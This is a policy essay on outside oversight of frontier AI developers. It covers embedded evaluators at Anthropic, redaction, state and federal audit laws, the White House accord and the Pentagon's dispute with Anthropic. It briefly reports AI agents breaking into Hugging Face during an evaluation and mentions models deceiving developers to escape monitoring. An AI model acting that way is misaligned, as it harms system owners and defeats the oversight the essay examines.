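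These terms are better than those of the February project, but redactions can still leave readers with little to check. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, especially if those developers are less careful. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, and METR said that much of it was open to several interpretations.

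Amodei has said that Anthropic may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would nonetheless be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She and Chiodo also worry that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may find it hard to criticise people they like. AI evaluators could rotate, as the NRC's resident inspectors do, but each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

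Independence may be harder still for a firm with other business in AI. Anthropic is also working with the consulting company Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture has useful knowledge of how customers use models, but it could lose work if a finding frightened those customers. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

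The METR arrangement provides some of the access that AAL-3 requires in Brundage and colleagues' scheme. It does not give auditors AAL-3's authority to examine anything they choose, and no separate body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the auditors' work.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have secrets worth protecting. A competitor could copy a training method, and a criminal could use a description of a model's weak safeguards. Evaluators can reduce these risks with strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename.

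Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can work more safely on site than remotely, because the company does not have to send access keys over the internet and can stop them from taking material away. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Employees can often move to a rival immediately, so an evaluator under such a rule might be less of a risk than an employee.

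Companies also fear that an honest report will end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security firm it had hired to investigate. If assessment is voluntary, a company that looks for its own failures may create evidence against itself, while a rival that doesn't look avoids that risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on what to redact and how to respond to legal demands. They also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would greatly weaken the evidence, because readers would see only the assessments that companies had allowed to be published.

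Cost seems a weaker objection for the largest companies. Anthropic's planned spending averages at least $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most demanding audit would cost several million. Finding qualified people is harder than paying for the audit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and such experts can usually earn far more by building models.

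### Does anyone assess a company's judgement?

Assessments so far have mostly concerned technical safety, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk or to their safety culture. Their proposal would cover both, but only as they bear on misuse, malfunction, security and harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It leaves out wider effects, such as economic upheaval or the loss of human skills. Auditors could therefore give a company an excellent result without asking whether it should be building the product at all.

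Even within safety, outsiders have mostly examined technical systems rather than the people who respond to them. METR's account of its work on Anthropic's monitoring does not mention any test of what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. The scope of the outside work at OpenAI excluded the company's response to the incident.

Technical assessors may also fail to notice who could get hurt. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) that companies test their systems as if every user were a typical adult, partly because the testers are mostly adult technical professionals. Chiodo's plan to match the audit team to the development team role for role would not solve this, because if the company employs nobody who understands children or dementia, the audit team won't include anyone who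 does.

Assessing a company's judgement would mean studying its past decisions. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could not tell whether the safety team had overruled anyone. An assessment team inside the company could find out by reading the dated messages, checking who first reported the problem, and asking the people involved separately whether anyone had wanted to launch anyway. The assessment team would also have to choose some cases itself, including launches that went ahead despite objections, and find out what happened to the careers of the people who objected. To avoid judging with hindsight, some of its members could read the file only up to the day of the decision, without knowing the outcome.

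Bank supervisors already do some of this. Since about 2011 the Dutch central bank has used psychologists to examine behaviour and culture at financial firms. They survey and interview staff, read documents and sit in on board meetings, where they might notice, for example, that nobody contradicts the chief executive. Directors may behave better while a supervisor is watching, so what staff say in private is an important check.

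Some evidence suggests that surveys of culture measure something real. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow and colleagues compared staff surveys from 63 American nuclear sites with other measures of safety, and sites with better survey results tended to do better on several of those measures. People at a well-run plant may simply give happier answers, so the study does not show that culture made the plants safer. A survey is also useful only if somebody acts on it. An outside assessor who had seen Boeing's 2016 survey could have told the FAA or the public about the pressure employees reported, if the assessor's agreement with the company allowed it.

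## What outside checks do current laws, bills and pledges provide for AI?

METR and Apollo Research worked inside AI companies in 2026 at the companies' invitation. As of the end of 2026, no American law in force requires a company to let an outsider examine a frontier model before releasing it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the European Union already expects outside evaluation of the most powerful models. Lawmakers in Washington and California have proposed going further.

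Most of these arrangements build on a frontier AI framework, a document in which a company explains which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who picks and pays them | What they may see | Standard | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | External evaluators and the European Commission | The company picks evaluators; the Commission can appoint its own | Enough of the model to test it properly | Mostly risk limits that the company sets | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or limits on the model |
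| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials | The state | What the company publishes or reports | The company's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Illinois' audit law (audits from January 2028) | A private auditor, every year | The company | Materials the audit needs | The law and the company's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
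| White House accord (pledged) | A private auditor | The company | Not specified | The company's own controls | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | A private auditor | The company | Records, staff and systems | The company's own framework, which must meet federal minimums | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, largest companies (proposed) | A licensed private assessor | The company | Records, staff and systems | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Recommendations, and an emergency order if disaster is imminent |
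| California's ASSURE Act (proposed) | Evaluators inside the company | The state assigns them | The company's work from the inside | Whether the company has dealt with severe risks | Emergency orders, including a halt to training or release |

### Outside evaluation in Europe

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce their systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which adds a duty to bring in outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

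A company that has signed must have qualified external evaluators test a new model. It can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. OpenAI could hardly have claimed that GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, was no more dangerous than an older one. But so few organisations can test such a model that a company might truthfully report finding nobody suitable.

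The company also writes the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission is a stronger check. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, appoint its own experts, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

The EU's rules also cover more than catastrophic risks. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and the Act bans some uses of AI outright. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that certain high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements. For most of those systems, the provider does this assessment itself.

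### California's first year

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers in California to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must also disclose how much outsiders took part in their risk assessments, but the law doesn't require them to involve any.

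According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on officials to verify it. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. Even so, the report concludes that the state needs better evaluators and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

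The duty to report incidents may not have applied to the year's best-known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether that or any other recent incident met the law's threshold. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke deception. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation.

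California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A shorter deadline would not have revealed Anthropic's January incident any sooner, because the deadline runs from when the company learns what happened. Philadelphia's police would not have heard about the false murder tip under any of these laws.

New York has amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and the Illinois law as a common model for the states. Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

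### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that these developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

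The Illinois law removes some of the worst incentives found in financial auditing. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not tie any payment to the result. But the company still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. Gujarat's auditors invented readings under a similar arrangement, and the Illinois law does not provide for backchecks.

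The auditor's access is also limited. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, gives the auditor all "materials" the audit reasonably needs but does not mention staff interviews. The company may bar the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. It may also remove trade secrets and security details from the copy it sends the state, so officials could find it hard to tell whether the auditor missed something.

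NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the audits test whether companies comply with their own standards. A company that promises less is therefore less likely to fail. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Had this rule applied when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the company would have had to justify the change, but it could still have made it.

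The fines are small for the companies the law covers. Each has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $3 million for a repeat violation would be less than 0.6% of one year's revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry these companies more than the fines.

AI companies backed the bill, which passed one chamber by 110 votes to 0 and the other by 52 to 5, according to Governing. James Hartmann of Anthropic told a hearing that leading companies should disclose their frameworks and assessment findings and report incidents, according to the local radio station Cities 92.9. OpenAI hopes matching state laws will add up to a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A careful company has good reason to want its rivals to follow the same rules. It may also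 prefer having an auditor it hires audit its own framework to the stricter rules it might otherwise face.

The Trump administration, which objects to state laws on AI developers, opposed the law, as did NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that companies cannot comply because there are no recognised standards or certified auditors for frontier safety. It is right about the shortage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), which is more sympathetic to outside assessment, also finds it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that measure what assessors intend. But an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without an agreed science of AI safety. Auditors would also have little reason to develop standards if no company had to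 hire them.

California has passed two laws on AI auditors, though neither requires developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September 2026, citing concerns raised by recent incidents, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law.

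The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed both laws because it feared auditing rules that applied only in California, while OpenAI supported them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes an earlier draft under which courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model hurt someone after an approved body had certified it. The final law contains no such protection. Virginia has gone less far, asking a state commission to recommend how to license IVOs, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

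### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls on their models, staff to monitor them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of directors to review the results. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that some companies were already doing some of this.

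He also expected the companies to police each other because a serious failure would put them all at risk, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, relies on similar logic, but the accord provides neither inspectors from rival companies nor a regulator to back them up.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters that it was very hard to have someone examine the models because they were so complex. Their complexity is a reason to choose auditors carefully, but the accord assumes that outside auditors can examine them. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in.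 A competent auditor with access to staff and emails might have found those warnings in time.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and its text says the steps might later become law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the year's hacking incidents.

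*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the directors' committee. An auditor hired by the first deadline could therefore start a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to audit. No date has been set for finishing the first audit.

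### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below.

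| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish a framework and have an outsider audit compliance every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

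The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also interview staff and examine systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The definition of a reportable incident is also wider. It would include loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt, so an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would be more likely to qualify.

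An IVO would have a harder task than an auditor, because it would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring benefits worth $500 billion and carry a 5% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $250 billion, so the model would pass on a simple weighing. Under the bill, the company would no longer make this judgement alone, but the decision would not go to the people at risk.

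The company would still choose and pay its IVO. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so a company could look for one whose methods suited it. Three provisions limit this danger:

- The Under Secretary could refuse or revoke a licence if an IVO was not independent of the industry, or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough.
- The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time.
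- The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the backchecks in Gujarat.

On the other hand, nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to do the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the threat of being sued also gives them a reason to be careful.

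If an IVO recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to explain its response. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice, though it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Breaking such an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

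This would let the government stop a company, but the government would bear the burden of proof, unlike under American drug law. A company could release a model unless an official found that a catastrophe was imminent and acted in time. The IVO requirement would also start only after the government had licensed an IVO that could take on a client, and companies would then have up to a year to hire one.

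The proposed FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, so Illinois could no longer enforce its audit requirement. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors say they want to protect the public without a patchwork of state rules or burdens on small companies. OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed the audit provisions in September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has supported such a federal mandate. A single national standard would also spare OpenAI from following different rules in each state.

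Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to start again.

### Rival bills from Anthropic and California

Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only after convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and defend the order later. Going to court first protects a company from a foolish or vindictive official, but it could take too long in an emergency. Anthropic's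 draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, goes further than either on the choice of evaluators. The state would assign people to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Of all these measures, this arrangement is closest to the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat. Companies would have to report incidents, including any like those of the past summer, within 24 hours. The state's emergency office could suspend a model's training, use or release.

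A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures, subject to independent verification, on how much computing power they devote to research, customers and reducing risk, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. The emergency office could set a minimum share for reducing risk and limit the computing power used for frontier research. California's attorney general and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills. The bills would partly conflict with another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on model development for three years.

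### Harms too small to count

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. The harm must meet the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion and come from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control. The FRONTIER Act also includes help with cyber weapons. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not meet this definition.

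Lawmakers had reasons to limit the law to catastrophes. Catastrophes are the hardest harms for companies to repair, and people with very different values agree that they are bad. A narrow law is also easier to pass and enforce. But it leaves OpenAI to make most of the ethical decisions in the Astra release, including whose values the model follows and how much legitimate work its safeguards may block.

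### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts are already considering some harms short of catastrophe. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

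The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly wants records on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Unlike an auditor, an investigator with these powers does not need the company's permission and can question people under oath.

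The FTC acts against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could give some legal force to otherwise voluntary promises. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might be deceiving them. This power is less useful against a company that makes no promises.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, under a California law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that the company is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. If they win, AI companies will have a financial reason to prevent such break-ins, whether or not they count as catastrophes.

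## Why should the overseers be trusted more than the developers?

Illinois, the European Union and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want outsiders to check AI companies, but nobody has certified those outsiders' ethical competence either. Auditors need no qualification in moral judgement, and officials probably understand a model less well than the engineers who trained it. Both also have their own interests. An auditor wants another contract, and an official may want to avoid conflict, secure a bigger budget or get a job in the industry.

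This objection has some historical support. Japan's nuclear regulator failed to act on a known danger before the Fukushima accident, and the FAA's own staff let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. Research regulators have also been too strict, interrupting the use of a hospital checklist that was preventing infections. If studying ethics doesn't reliably improve the conduct of ethics professors, holding a government post is unlikely to improve the conduct of regulators. David Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to inspectors as much as to chief executives. On this view, external oversight moves decisions from people who understand the technology to people who don't, without making anyone more virtuous.

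Defenders of oversight argue that it adds a second judgement by people with different interests, and that it makes both developers and overseers explain themselves to someone else. Overseers can provide these benefits without being better people than developers.

### A second opinion from a worse judge

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company approves 30% of the models that are too dangerous to release and holds back 10% of the safe ones. An outside reviewer who knows less makes more mistakes of both kinds, approving 50% of the dangerous models and objecting to 20% of the safe ones. If both must approve a release, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 15% of the dangerous models get through, but 28% of the safe ones are delayed, up from 10%. The extra delays are worth accepting if a dangerous release could cause a catastrophe, but not if the worst it could do is embarrass the company.

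The benefit depends on the reviewer and the company making unrelated mistakes. If the reviewer approves every dangerous model that the company approves, 30% still get through and the reviewer adds only delay. This could easily happen when reviewers have trained at the same companies, use the same tests and share the same assumptions, even if they are financially independent of the company.

Overseers also need to be checked, but the checks don't have to end with a perfectly trustworthy person. A company can sue a regulator, a court can examine the regulator's reasons, a legislature can change the law, and voters can replace the legislature. Each of these checks can fail, and they fail together when an overseer acts in secret or judges are unwilling to question it.

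Private auditors have a weaker claim than officials to decide how much risk strangers should bear, because voters cannot remove them. They have no more right than a company to make that decision. Auditors can legitimately check whether a company meets a limit, but someone else has to set it.

### Too few assessors, with too many ties

Qualified people are scarce, and government pay makes them harder to recruit. In 2025 most American civil servants on the general pay scale could earn no more than $195,200 a year. That June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few engineers get such offers, but a government cannot match even ordinary salaries at a frontier company.

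Some people accept lower pay to work in oversight. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to assess AI companies part-time, and creating bodies like the PCAOB, which can use public powers but pay more than the government does. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to invest in CAISI, the government's own evaluator. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without enough federal staff, that draft was "just words on paper" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

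Many of the people best qualified to assess AI companies own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar a company's lead auditor from owning its shares but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Someone who had recently left the company could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor with no such ties. These compromises are sensible, but a lead auditor could end up signing conclusions that only the conflicted specialist understands.

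Dependence on fees is harder to avoid. Rules in other fields commonly limit each client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. An auditor that earned equal fees from five frontier companies would need to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere to meet the 15% limit, and at least half to meet the 10% limit. It could find this work among smaller AI companies, but selling advice to the frontier companies would make it more dependent on them.

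King hopes that competition will keep the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act honest and efficient, since no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer could also shop for a lenient verifier, so the scheme relies heavily on the government's power to revoke a verifier's licence. Fathom, a nonprofit, says the verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. It takes no money from AI companies, but it is promoting an approach it helped develop.

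Outcomes are a poor test of a verifier, because catastrophes are rare enough that even a lax verifier could go years without one. By the time a failure gave the government grounds to revoke the licence, the catastrophe would already have happened. To catch a lax verifier earlier, the government would have to repeat some of the verifier's work, which requires the skilled staff that Branch was worried about.

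### When the government wants the model for itself

Anthropic's terms barred the American military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. The company refused, and on 3 March he formally declared that using Claude posed a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). President Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

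After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, a senior Pentagon official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The Pentagon's argument was still serious, because an army cannot rely on a supplier that may withdraw during a battle. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight.

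However, one of Anthropic's restrictions protected Americans from their own government. Officials who want to use AI for surveillance are badly placed to judge whether a limit on surveillance is reasonable. The officials had also tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which went well beyond choosing another supplier.

The courts have so far given Anthropic only partial protection. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California set aside a supply chain risk designation made under one law. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

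On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader law, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and could thereby deny the military functions it needs. The company's good intentions did not matter to the majority, because the law's definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not to punish it for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the next supplier could face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a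 threat.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

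Even a victory for Anthropic would come late, because the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company by September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed one company's financial loss against "judicial management" of military AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Courts may therefore be least willing to restrain a government when it invokes national security, which it can do for almost any frontier model.

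The Pentagon was acting as a customer in this dispute, so the case does not show that safety regulators are untrustworthy. But the president would also appoint the officials who could suspend a model under the FRONTIER Act, and a company that had refused a military request might reasonably fear them. Conversely, a government that depends on a model may overlook its faults. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military relies on. Read literally, the memo could make a company ask permission before fixing a safety problem.

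These are good reasons to separate AI's safety regulator from the agencies that buy and use AI, as Congress did with nuclear power in 1974. They are weaker reasons to leave decisions to developers, who would face the same government without an independent body to support them. The dispute at least produced published rulings and a dissent, while arguments between a company's safety team and its chief executive usually stay private.

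### Delay and the advantage of size

Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, shows the risk of rules that cover almost everyone. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of apps in Google's store disappeared after it, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps were probably invasive or little used, but others might have become valuable. Such rules can also favor large companies, which can spread legal costs over more customers. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers after the law took effect, and that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share relative to its smaller rivals.

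Rules for frontier AI can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. King notes that the FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on companies that don't train frontier models. Its first audit requirement applies to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for an audit at the lowest assurance level is $600,000, which is 0.06% of $1 billion. Delay could cost more than the audit, since a model held back for several months may no longer be competitive.

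The bill may exempt too much. A developer falls into its strictest tier only if it exceeds both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid that tier because it had nothing to sell yet. King wants either threshold to be enough. He also points out that the government could raise the amount of computing power that defines a frontier model but could not lower it, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

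Companies also worry about protecting their secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that "aggressive" auditing in the earlier draft could put those secrets at risk. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that companies can manage this risk with strict confidentiality terms, at least for a small team.

### A certificate for bad implants

Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone to around 300,000 women. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm that the company paid, had approved its quality system since 1997. The certifiers announced their visits in advance, and staff hid the evidence. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported that too many implants were rupturing. Until then, the certificate had given surgeons and patients a reason not to worry.

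AI audits could mislead people in the same way. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord does not say who is qualified to assess a company or what independence means. An assessor could examine a few safeguards, perhaps ones it had helped to design, and customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the accord.

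Like a weak ethics board, a weak audit can be worse than none if it makes other people less careful. Suppose a model's customers would catch half of its dangerous faults without an audit. An auditor catches 20%, but the customers trust the audit, so they check less and catch only 25%. If the checks are independent, together they catch 40%, which is less than the customers caught alone. The audit would have to catch at least a third of the faults to bring the total back to half.

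Better audits would help, as would reports that are clear about their limits. After the implant scandal, the European Union required certifiers to make unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the scope of every AI audit, what they could not see and how much confidence the result deserves. They also want a certificate to lapse or be downgraded when the company makes important changes to the model. But they warn that companies may learn to satisfy the auditor's measures without becoming safer. Auditors therefore need freedom to change their tests and follow up on anything suspicious.

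### Which lessons transfer from other industries?

Much of the case for outside checks on AI draws on industries unlike it. Hatz describes critics who think nuclear technology is too different from AI to be a useful guide. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military hardware, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. AI also changes faster, private companies do more of the development, and people disagree more about how dangerous it is.

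Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ. It can supply concepts, suggest options that would otherwise seem too radical, or show why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software. This is persuasive, but her review covers only work that used the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI. Scholars who thought the comparison was worthless had little reason to write such work, so we can't use the review to estimate how many of them there are.

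The critics' points also apply more to weapons treaties than to the inspection of power plants. For inspection, four similarities matter most.

| What helps an inspector | Where it was present | How AI differs | What follows for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Gujarat's limit on soot | Companies set many of their own danger thresholds | Weaker case for letting auditors judge what is safe enough |
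| Measurable harm | Workplace injuries in California | Catastrophes are too rare to count | Weaker evidence that any system works, including self-regulation |
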